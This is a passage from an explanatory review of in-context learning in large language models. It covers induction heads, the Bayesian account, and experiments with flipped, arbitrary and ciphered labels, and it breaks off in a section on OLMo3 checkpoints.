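# Pattern matching and rule learning in the in-context learning of large language models

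## In-context learning and what counts as learning a rule

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to the model. For example, if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model will usually translate the fourth. Researchers first saw this ability across a wide range of tasks in 2020, with OpenAI's GPT-3, and they still disagree about how it works. The model may work out a general rule from the examples, identify a task it learned in training, or simply continue a pattern in the text. In easy cases, all of these lead to the same correct answer.

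A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. Most language models work from left to right, estimating each token's probability from the tokens before it. In the notation of Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025), the probability of a whole sequence is p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. The model learns to make these estimates during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. An algorithm compares the model's predictions with the actual next token throughout a huge body of text, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error.

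The prompt is the text a user gives to the finished model. A demonstration is an example in the prompt that pairs an input with its answer, and the query is the new input that follows the demonstrations. A "ten-shot" prompt has ten demonstrations. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-shot example. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes the query "Marie Curie was" by assigning the highest probability to "Polish".

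Training makes lasting changes to a model's weights, whereas in-context learning changes only the text on which the model conditions its next prediction, so the effect disappears when the prompt is removed. OpenAI did not explicitly train GPT-3 to learn from demonstrations, and a string of unrelated examples looks quite different from the ordinary prose in its training data.

### Attention heads and induction heads

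GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Given a text of the form A B … A, it raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that stores, at each token's position, information about the previous token. The induction head can then match the second A to the information about A stored at B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation. The procedure is general in the sense that it works for any A and B, but it is still a form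 of copying.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence in small attention-only models, but mainly correlations in large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured accuracy on ten-shot tasks as they switched off different heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads carry a "function vector", a compact internal encoding of the task. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the function-vector heads were left intact. Removing the function-vector heads reduced accuracy severely. Copying by induction heads therefore looks like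 a real mechanism in these models, though it seems to explain their few-shot accuracy poorly.

### Four things a model may be doing

Suppose a prompt contains four short reviews with made-up labels: "A wonderful film" is foo, "A tedious film" is bar, "A moving film" is foo, and "A clumsy film" is bar. The query is "A dreadful film".

A model that copies a surface pattern may pick up only the alternation of the labels and answer foo. A model that recognises a known task can identify the task as sorting reviews and the possible answers as foo and bar, but it can't determine which is correct, because nothing in pretraining ties "foo" to praise. A model that chooses among functions learned in pretraining selects the one that separates praise from blame, because it fits the pairs, and answers bar. A model that induces a new function would also answer bar, so this query doesn't distinguish between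 the last two kinds of model.

Suppose the prompt includes two more demonstrations, "A tedious book" labeled foo and "A wonderful book" labeled bar, and the query is now "A moving book". No single familiar way of sorting fits all six pairs. One rule that does is that foo means praise for films and blame for books.

| What the model does | "A dreadful film", after four demonstrations | "A moving book", after six |
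|---|---|---|
| Copies the alternation of labels | foo | foo |
| Recognises a known task, nothing more | foo or bar, at chance | foo or bar, at chance |
| Chooses the best-fitting known function | bar | foo (praise against blame fits four pairs of six) |
| Induces the new function | bar | bar |

Researchers usually use a coarser division, between task recognition and task learning, from *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023). Task recognition means using the demonstrations only to identify a task already known from pretraining. Formally, the prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels but not on which label goes with which input, so shuffling the labels would leave it unchanged. Task learning means learning an input-to-answer mapping from the demonstrations that pretraining did not supply. Recognition alone can give a good score when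 the labels are "positive" and "negative", since the model already knows what those words mean, but with "foo" and "bar" recognition only narrows down the possible answers.

There is some evidence that different parts of a model handle task recognition and task learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) scored the attention heads of Llama-3-8B and several other models on eight-shot prompts. A head scored high for recognition if its output pointed towards the label words as a group, and high for learning if it raised the correct label above the other labels. Induction heads resembled the recognition heads. The top tenth of them ranked at roughly the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. The review example suggests why this happens. If every label follows the word "Label" and a colon, an induction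 head at the final colon finds all the earlier colons and copies what followed them, which includes both foo and bar.

Task learning is still weaker than rule induction, which means working out from examples a general rule that also gives the right answer for inputs unlike those examples. In the four-review prompt, a model only has to link "foo" to praise, because it already learned to distinguish praise from blame in pretraining. A model that makes this link meets Pan and colleagues' test for task learning but has induced hardly anything. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may map the patterns in a prompt back to concepts from pretraining, which one could call an advanced form of task recognition.

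### The Bayesian account

Xie and colleagues offered a theory in which recognising, choosing and perhaps even inducing are the same calculation. Every document in the training data has some hidden property, a "concept" or task, that shapes what comes next. A biography of a scientist, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer which concept is at work, and it does the same with a prompt. Written as a sum over separate tasks, the account is

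p(answer | query, demonstrations) = Σ over tasks of p(answer | query, task) × p(task | demonstrations).

The model averages the answers that different tasks would give, weighting each task by its probability given the demonstrations, p(task | demonstrations). By Bayes' rule, this posterior probability is proportional to the task's prior probability times the probability of the demonstrations under that task.

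Suppose a prompt flips the sentiment labels, marking good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". If the prior probability is 0.99 for ordinary labels and 0.01 for flipped ones, the odds in favour of the flipped task start at 1 to 99. If each flipped demonstration is nine times as likely under the flipped task as under the ordinary one, it multiplies those odds by nine. The odds are 81 to 99 after two demonstrations and 729 to 99 after three.

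| Flipped demonstrations | Posterior for the flipped task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.99 |

A factor of nine would arise if each task gave its own label 90% of the time and the opposite label 10%. The probability of a flipped answer to the query would then be 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46 after two demonstrations, and about 0.80 after three. The third demonstration makes the flipped answer the more likely one by changing only the weights on two tasks the model already had.

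Real models show a slower version of this curve. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fits a formula of this type, prior odds plus accumulated evidence, to Llama-3.1-8B and other models of similar size. One of its tests used sentences from financial news with flipped sentiment labels. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data, across prompts of different lengths and different artificial adjustments to the model's internal activations. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of demonstrations, so later demonstrations counted for less than the constant factor of nine would imply. The formula was also fitted to averages over many prompts, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can match average behaviour without describing the mechanism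 that produces it.

Direct evidence contradicts the strict version of the Bayesian account. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor that invents further data points and then conditions on them must arrive, on average, at the forecast it had before, since invented data contain no evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with simple synthetic data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models violated the condition in some settings, mostly when the run of invented data was long. Xie and colleagues' theorem covers only text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random process, and it requires each demonstration to carry more information about the task than the unnatural jumps between demonstrations take away. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*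 (2026) also cautions that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. The Bayesian account seems safest as an approximate description of how belief shifts between tasks.

In Bayesian inference, a rule with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues explicitly assume that the task behind the prompt belongs to the family of tasks in pretraining. In their experiments, a small transformer pretrained on text from five artificial concepts improved with more demonstrations of those concepts, but failed on five random concepts from outside the family.

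On that reading, no model ever learns a new task from its prompt, but the reading depends on how wide the prior is. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a memorising predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks in the training data, from a generalising predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution from which those tasks came. A task that is impossible under the first prior may be merely unfamiliar under the second. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses "new" in roughly this sense, counting a linear regression as new if its coefficients were not on the finite list used in pretraining, even though they come from the same bell curve. Such a task is newer than a new input to a known function, but not as new as a different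 kind of function. The difference between choosing a known rule and inducing a new one is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim that a model learned a new rule means little unless its author specifies what the rule is new relative to.

### What a rigorous test needs

An item is in distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the examples the model learned from, and out of distribution otherwise. In-context learning involves two sets of examples, the training data and the demonstrations in the prompt, and an item can be in distribution for one but not the other. If the demonstrations are short film reviews with flipped labels, another such review is typical of the prompt but unusual in the training data. A 900-word review would be out of distribution for these demonstrations, although reviews of that length are common on the web.

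A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The same model can behave very differently with and without a chain of thought, so a result needs to specify whether the model used one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal gave language models all the probabilities needed for a Bayesian calculation and asked for the posterior. Without reasoning, five open-weight models, among them Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, drifted far from the right answer after a few pieces of evidence. The three with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when it was on. This shows that those three could carry out the calculation in writing, but it does not settle whether their ordinary next-token predictions follow Bayes' rule.

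Their test is a useful model in other respects. For each of five artificial worlds, they had a language model invent names for proteins, attributes and experiments, and they set the probabilities linking them at random, so no training text could contain the answers. Because they had specified every probability, they could also compute the correct posterior, exactly in the simpler worlds, and measure how far each model's answers were from it. The test does not cover the discovery of rules, because the prompt states the rules of the world in full.

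New names do not guarantee a new rule, as the four film reviews show, so a test also has to control contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in the training data. One way is to train a small transformer from scratch on generated data, as Xie and colleagues and Raventós and colleagues did. The experimenter then knows exactly what the model has seen, but the model is very different from the ones people use. Experimenters who want results about large commercial models usually have to generate new items and argue that the rule behind them is rare.

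A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Sixty per cent on a two-label task is ten points above guessing, but it may be no better than task recognition alone achieves. Experimenters can estimate that level by giving the demonstrations random labels. Experiments that switch off parts of a model need a baseline too, because removing any part may do some harm. Yin and Steinhardt could interpret the harm from removing induction heads only because they had also removed heads at random.

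Most importantly, the rule and the pattern must give different answers to the query. "A dreadful film" distinguishes alternating the labels from judging sentiment, but "A moving book" is needed to distinguish judging sentiment from following the combined rule. Raventós and colleagues could make this kind of distinction with unusual precision. For each regression prompt, they calculated the predictions of two ideal learners, one limited to the pretraining tasks and one open to all tasks, and measured which prediction was closer to the transformer's output. In tasks that use words, experimenters have to anticipate shallow strategies one by one and can easily miss some. For example, a model that merely repeats the latest label answers "bar" to both review queries and is right both times.

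## Tests that change the labels or words in the demonstrations

Researchers can test whether a model uses the pairing of inputs and answers by breaking the pairing and measuring how far accuracy falls. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* with six language models, ranging from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They used 26 datasets for tasks such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and question answering, and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. To save money, they tested the two largest models on only six of the datasets. They compared prompts that had correct labels with prompts in which each label was picked at random from the possible ones. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

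Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Replacing the input sentences with text from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. So the demonstrations seem to have helped mainly through task recognition, by showing which answers were possible and what kind of text to expect.

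The experiment shows that a model can get most of the benefit of demonstrations without correct pairs, but not that the model ignores the pairs. In a task with two labels, a random label is right half the time. In the Bayesian example above, each flipped demonstration multiplied the odds of the flipped task by nine. A correct one would divide them by nine, so eight of each would leave the odds at their starting value of 1 to 99. A learner that weighed every pair would therefore still use the ordinary meaning of the labels.

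Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification. This suggests that the pairing of inputs with labels had some influence even on a fairly small model.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how five families of models respond to flipped labels. They used six datasets with two labels each, and 16 demonstrations per label. They flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all, but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that is right 90% of the time with ordinary labels would therefore score 10% if all the labels were flipped and it followed them perfectly.

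The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 ended up near chance but not clearly below it, which means that it no longer followed the usual meaning of the labels but didn't follow the flipped meaning either. Flipping half the labels in a two-label task is the same as randomising them, so random labels are the midpoint of this experiment. This is why Min and colleagues could find so little effect with random labels, while Wei, Wei and colleagues found a large one with flipped labels.

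Wei, Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meanings of labels emerges as models get larger. The evidence is strongest within PaLM, whose three versions (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data. It is weaker across model families because OpenAI hadn't published the size of text-davinci-002, and the researchers classed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as a "small" model based on its behavior.

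Later results also make a fixed size threshold unlikely. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes flipped-label tests on transformers and other models, including Mamba2-1.3B and Zamba2-1.2B. Mamba2 is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens, and Zamba2 is a hybrid of a state-space model and a transformer. On tasks that depended on understanding the text in the prompt, all the models learned the flipped labels, though transformers gained the most from extra demonstrations.

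A model can fail a flipped-label test because it can't learn the new pairing, or because it can learn it but the old meaning of the words is stronger. Meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" help to separate these causes, because they have no old meaning to overcome. When Wei, Wei and colleagues replaced the real labels with these, small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance while PaLM-540B scored well above it. On easier tasks, such as judging film reviews, even small models beat chance.

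The two tests gave different results for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM with "foo" and "bar" (by 9.6 points at the 8-billion size). But no Flan-PaLM model followed flipped labels enough to score below random guessing. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning a pairing, but had strengthened their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. Such training doesn't always have this effect, since OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and it followed the flipped labels more than any PaLM model did.

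### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan and colleagues measured task recognition by a model's accuracy when the demonstrations had random labels, and task learning by its accuracy when they had abstract labels such as 0 and 1. They also tested prompts with correct labels. The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Models tended to link "0" with negative sentiment, so the researchers drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every prompt.

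Even the smallest GPT-3 model showed recognition, scoring about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Larger models and more demonstrations did little to raise accuracy with random labels. Accuracy with abstract labels rose steeply with both model size and the number of demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with abstract labels as with correct ones, though the largest LLaMA did not. Learning was slower on harder tasks, with accuracy rising less steeply for inference between sentences than for sentiment.

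These curves also qualify Min and colleagues' result. Most of their experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer with 16 demonstrations, where correct and random labels give similar scores. The gap widens with larger models and more demonstrations, because a model can recognize a task from demonstrations with random labels but needs correct labels to learn from them.

The prompts with random labels described the task in ordinary language, while those with abstract labels had no description, so the difference in scores may not come from the labels alone. A model given abstract labels may also only be attaching 0 and 1 to a distinction it already knew, as with "foo" and "bar" in the four film reviews. Later experiments with transformers trained on known families of functions support the idea that success with abstract labels can be a form of retrieval.

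### Training a model to use the labels

If instruction tuning strengthens the ordinary meanings of labels, a different kind of training might weaken them. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM models further on 22 datasets, with the instructions removed and the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The models could do well on this training data only by using the demonstrations. The researchers then tested them on 11 other datasets, with symbols that had not appeared in the training.

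| Model | No instructions, arbitrary labels: before | After symbol tuning | Instructions and ordinary labels: before | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 63.9% | 57.6% |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 50.5% | 60.3% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 58.1% | 63.6% | 82.2% | 84.4% |

Random guessing would score 42.4% on these datasets, so the smallest model had been doing little better than guessing when its labels were arbitrary. Its drop in accuracy with ordinary labels suggests that the training made it rely too little on what it had learned before.

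Wei, Hou and colleagues also tested symbol-tuned models on flipped labels, which the training had never included. They flipped the labels of both the demonstrations and the queries, so a high score here means that the model followed the flip. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion and 34.0 for the 540-billion. The gains are large because the instruction-tuned models started far below chance. After symbol tuning, the models did at least as well on average as the original PaLM, which had no instruction tuning, but their average was still not significantly better than guessing. On some datasets, they scored well above chance.

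So symbol tuning restored an ability that instruction tuning had suppressed, but this ability was limited even before instruction tuning. Wei, Hou and colleagues also gave the models four demonstrations of an operation on lists of numbers, such as removing the last element. Symbol tuning improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points and the 540-billion-parameter model by 3.6, although the training contained only text classification. This suggests that the models had been weaker before partly because they used demonstrations less readily.

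### Swapping the words in the inputs

All of these tests leave the inputs in plain English, so a model can use them to recognise the task. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to abstract labels and changed the inputs instead. They kept the ordinary labels but replaced some words in the text with unrelated ones. In the reversible version, a given word always has the same replacement, and no two words share a replacement. In the irreversible version, they pick a replacement at random each time the word appears.

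Suppose that they swap "wonderful" and "tedious" and leave the other words alone:

| Original text | Label | Reversible swap | Irreversible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wonderful film | positive | A copper film | A copper film |
| A tedious plot | negative | A seven plot | A window plot |
| A wonderful cast | positive | A copper cast | A seven cast |
| A wonderful score | (query) | A copper score | A ladder score |

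The model can answer "positive" after the reversible swap because "copper" appears in two positive reviews in the prompt, but nothing in the prompt connects "ladder" to either label after the irreversible swap.

Let c be the reversible substitution and h the function that gives the right label for ordinary text. The right label for a ciphered text x is h(c⁻¹(x)), where c⁻¹ undoes the substitution. The irreversible version has no c⁻¹, so a model cannot learn to recover the original text.

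This comparison controls for task recognition because both prompts have the same labels and layout, and the same words stay in plain English. The model can recognise the task equally well in both from words such as "film", "plot" and "positive", so the difference in accuracy measures the benefit of consistency. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.7% on Amazon reviews with the irreversible swap and 72.3% with the reversible one. Recognition could account for all of the first score, but the extra 7.6 points depend on the model using the fixed pattern of replacements.

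The next table gives the gap, in percentage points, for four models with 20 demonstrations. SST-2 consists of film reviews, the task in HellaSwag is to choose the best ending to a passage, and the task in WinoGrande is to identify what a pronoun or blank refers to.

| Dataset (share of vocabulary swapped) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | +4.8 | +4.5 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
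| Amazon reviews (60%) | +7.6 | +5.3 | +3.0 | +4.2 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | +2.2 | +9.5 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | +1.8 | +1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Thirteen of the 16 gaps are positive. For Llama on Amazon reviews, the gap grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with 50, as one would expect if the model were learning from the prompt. On HellaSwag, it shrank from 2.5 to 0.8. Fang and colleagues found similar gaps in Llama 3.1 70B and in the instruction-tuned 8B model, which is slightly at odds with Pan and colleagues' finding that task learning improves with size.

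The gap is good evidence of learning from the demonstrations, but weaker evidence of deciphering. In the example above, a model can answer correctly by linking "copper" to "positive" without working out that "copper" means "wonderful". This shortcut works for sentiment, where the same words keep appearing with the same label. It should be much less useful in HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the answer is one of the options in each question. Most of the gaps in those two datasets are small, which is consistent with word-to-label links explaining much of the result. This isn't conclusive, because Fang and colleagues also swapped fewer words in them.

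They looked for more direct evidence inside Llama 3.1 8B by checking which word its intermediate layers favoured just before each swapped word. As the prompt went on, the model began to rank the replacement above the original in the reversible version, but not in the irreversible one. Simple repetition could produce the same pattern, because a fixed replacement appears many times in the prompt, while the random replacements are spread over hundreds of words. A model that only favours recently seen words would therefore also favour the fixed replacements.

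### The claim that small models cannot flip labels

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (November 2025) returned to flipped labels and concluded that small models can't redefine what a label means from a few examples. This is a much stronger conclusion than the earlier work drew. He tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight classification tasks with up to eight demonstrations. His main evidence was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task.

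The zero follows from how he defined the rate. Write y for the true label of a query and φ(y) for the flipped one. The override rate is the probability that

prediction = y **and** prediction = φ(y).

The override rate would have been zero whatever the models did, because no prediction can match both the correct label and its flipped version. A positive review's flipped label is negative, and the tasks with three or four labels rotate them (WORLD becomes SPORTS, SPORTS becomes BUSINESS and so on), so φ(y) never equals y. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would have had the same override rate as one that ignored them completely.

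The paper's abstract describes the rate differently, as correctness under the flipped meanings. Krishna Kumar did measure that, under the name "prompt alignment", and it was far from zero. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight flipped demonstrations, 52.6% of predictions on SST-2 matched the flipped label and 47.4% matched the true one. There are only two labels and the count leaves out unclassifiable answers, so every counted prediction must match one or the other. The paper's claim that the model's answers to these reviews satisfied neither mapping therefore can't be right.

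| Dataset | Matched true label | Matched flipped label | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 48.4% | 51.6% | 0% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |
| MNLI (sentence inference, three labels) | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| AG News (topics, four labels) | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |

A figure of 52.6% doesn't show that the model learned the flipped rule either. It might have followed the flip after some sets of demonstrations and not others, or it might have been guessing on each review. The demonstrations did have a large effect, since without them the model was right on 90.4% of the reviews. The results on topics are closer to what Krishna Kumar claimed. The rotated labels disrupted the model's answers without leading it to the new rule, though eight demonstrations spread over four labels give only about two examples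 of each.

The base version of the same model, which has had no instruction tuning, followed the flipped labels more often. On SST-2, its accuracy against the true labels was 83.4% after two flipped demonstrations, 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight. It therefore matched the flipped label on about 63% of reviews after eight demonstrations, the most the experiment tested, and that rate was still rising. Other models followed the flipped labels less often; Gemma-3-4B matched them on only 18% of SST-2 reviews after eight demonstrations.

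Bigelow and colleagues used longer prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Krishna Kumar also tested. When the three labels in a financial news task were rotated, the model eventually assigned the rotated labels, although it needed many more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore assign flipped labels, but eight demonstrations are often too few.

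Each of Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. A model that gave the true label may have been following the instruction. An experimenter would have to remove the instruction to measure the effect of the label words alone.

### Label tests in 2026

Most of the 2026 work on labels still uses fairly small models, partly because the researchers want to examine how they work internally. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) tested four base models from the Qwen3 family on familiar distinctions, such as animals versus food and English versus Spanish. Each prompt had 12 demonstrations, which used the natural labels, the same labels swapped, or invented labels.

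They measured the margin between the two answers, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrated label is than the other. With natural labels, the demonstrations and the meaning of the words push the same way. With exchanged labels they push in opposite directions. If R is the push from the demonstrations and P the push from word meaning, then

natural margin = R + P, and flipped margin = R − P.

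Half the sum of the two margins gives R, and half their difference gives P.

| Model | Natural labels | Flipped labels | R (demonstrations) | P (word meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model the two forces cancel, while in the largest the flipped label is nearly three times as probable as the true one at the average margin. The larger models associate the label words more strongly with their usual meanings, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster with model size. This helps to explain how Wei, Wei and colleagues' large models could flip labels. The Flan-PaLM result doesn't hold for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Both forces are about two and a half times as strong as in the base model (R = 7.30,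 P = 6.75), and the flipped margin stays slightly positive. All of these prompts use distinctions the models have already learned, so R measures only how well a model attaches labels to familiar classes.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave eight descriptions of cats and dogs, labelled at random with the meaningless words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", to base models of up to 8 billion parameters. Asked about a dog, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". This is an extreme form of the label-set effect that Min and colleagues had found. Liu takes it as evidence against the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But eight nonsense answers in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too, even if they give no clue to which word it will be.

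Larger models seem much more sensitive to wrong labels than the models of 2022 were. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tested models that answer questions about images. Shuffling the demonstration labels hardly affected the small Qwen3-VL models, but it made the larger ones score lower than they did with no demonstrations.

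With correct labels, the same demonstrations could overcome strong expectations. A model shown a picture of a peacock edited to have three legs often answers "2", because birds have two. Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 points on altered images, but by only 2.9 points on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on altered images. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, both kinds of image should have benefited. Wang and colleagues think the models could already count legs, and that the demonstrations led them to use the image instead of what they knew about birds.

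A flipped-label test can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't otherwise show. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) tests whether a model can tell which of two changes was made to its internal activations, setting some of them to zero (dropout) or adding random noise. After one demonstration of each, Qwen3-32B did better when the labels "Dropout" and "Noise" were correct than when they were flipped. Neutral labels such as X and Y served as a control, since flipping those shouldn't matter. Gemma 4 31B had a similar but much weaker preference for the correct labels, perhaps too weak to show up without demonstrations.

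The closest test on leading commercial models of 2026 uses numbers instead of labels. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) asked models including GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 to predict the output of a linear equation. The prompt could contain demonstrations and a description, which gave a guess at the equation's coefficients and stated how precise the guess was and how likely it was to be about the right equation.

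Nguyen and colleagues calculated how much an ideal predictor would rely on such a guess. With five coefficients, a very precise guess that is certainly relevant is worth about 106 demonstrations. If there is a one in ten chance that the guess belongs to a different equation, it is worth fewer than five. Demonstrations can then restore much of its value, because the predictor can use them to check whether the guess fits. After 100 demonstrations, the guess is worth another 83.5.

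Without reasoning, the language models relied too little on precise guesses. When one guess in ten really was irrelevant, the three models tested with reasoning relied less on a guess that the demonstrations contradicted, as an ideal predictor would. But the prompt included a warning that the guess might be wrong. A flipped-label prompt usually has no such warning, and it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining, so we can't infer from this result how readily GPT-6 Sol would label a bad review "positive".

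## Demonstrations whose answers repeat or count upwards

In a flipped-label test, the demonstrations conflict with the ordinary meaning of the labels. Demonstrations can also contain two patterns that agree until the query arrives. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, wrote prompts in which every demonstration has the right answer, but the answers also happen to repeat or count upwards. The query then breaks the run. This is a short version of one prompt:

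| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 8 − 7 = ? | 1 |
| Demonstration | 1 + 1 = ? | 2 |
| Demonstration | 192 − 189 = ? | 3 |
| Query | 68 − 60 = ? | 4 by continuing the run, 8 by subtracting |

The real prompts for this task had 32 demonstrations, so the answers counted from 1 to 32 and the run continued with 33. There were eight tasks, four with repeated answers and four with successive ones:

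| Task | Demonstrations | Their answers | Query | By copying | By doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tracing | 8 | 10, 10, 10 … | x = 22; x = x + 13; print(x) | 10 | 35 |
| Letter counting | 4 | 2, 2, 2 … | How many r's are in "nontool"? | 2 | 0 |
| Logic | 64 | True, True … | All hares are lagomorphs. Frank is a lagomorph. Is Frank a hare? | True | False |
| Algebra | 4 | 83, 83, 83 … | 89 = 73 + a. What is a? | 83 | 16 |
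| Number words | 10 | one, two, three … | What is six minus five? | eleven | one |
| Letters | 10 | A, B, C … | What is the third letter of "BLANK"? | K | A |
| Arithmetic | 32 | 1, 2, 3 … | 68 − 62 = ? | 33 | 6 |
| Even numbers | 32 | 2, 4, 6 … | 68 − 62 = ? | 66 | 6 |

Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the correct answer and the copied one, and counted the model as right if the correct answer was more probable. They averaged the results over four random draws of demonstrations. A score of 0% means that the model assigned the copied answer a higher probability every time.

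Both rules fit all the demonstrations, so the prompt alone doesn't determine which one the model should follow. On the Bayesian account, the choice depends on the prior and on how reliably the model can do the task. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer to each sum, while the counting rule assigns 0.99 to each next number. Each step of the run then favours counting by a factor of 1.1, or about 19 over 31 steps. Slight unreliability at arithmetic would therefore favour continuing the pattern in the answers. The test measures which rule a model follows, which isn't quite the same as whether it can learn one.

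### Sudden switches in OLMo3

The main experiments used two OLMo3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their developers have released hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Wen and colleagues ran the same tests on checkpoints from throughout pretraining.

On letter counting, the 7B model stayed near 0% throughout. It may have had a strong tendency to copy, or it may have been unable to count letters and used the only number in the prompt instead. The control tests covered sentiment, topics, maths word problems and general knowledge, but not letter counting with varied answers, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

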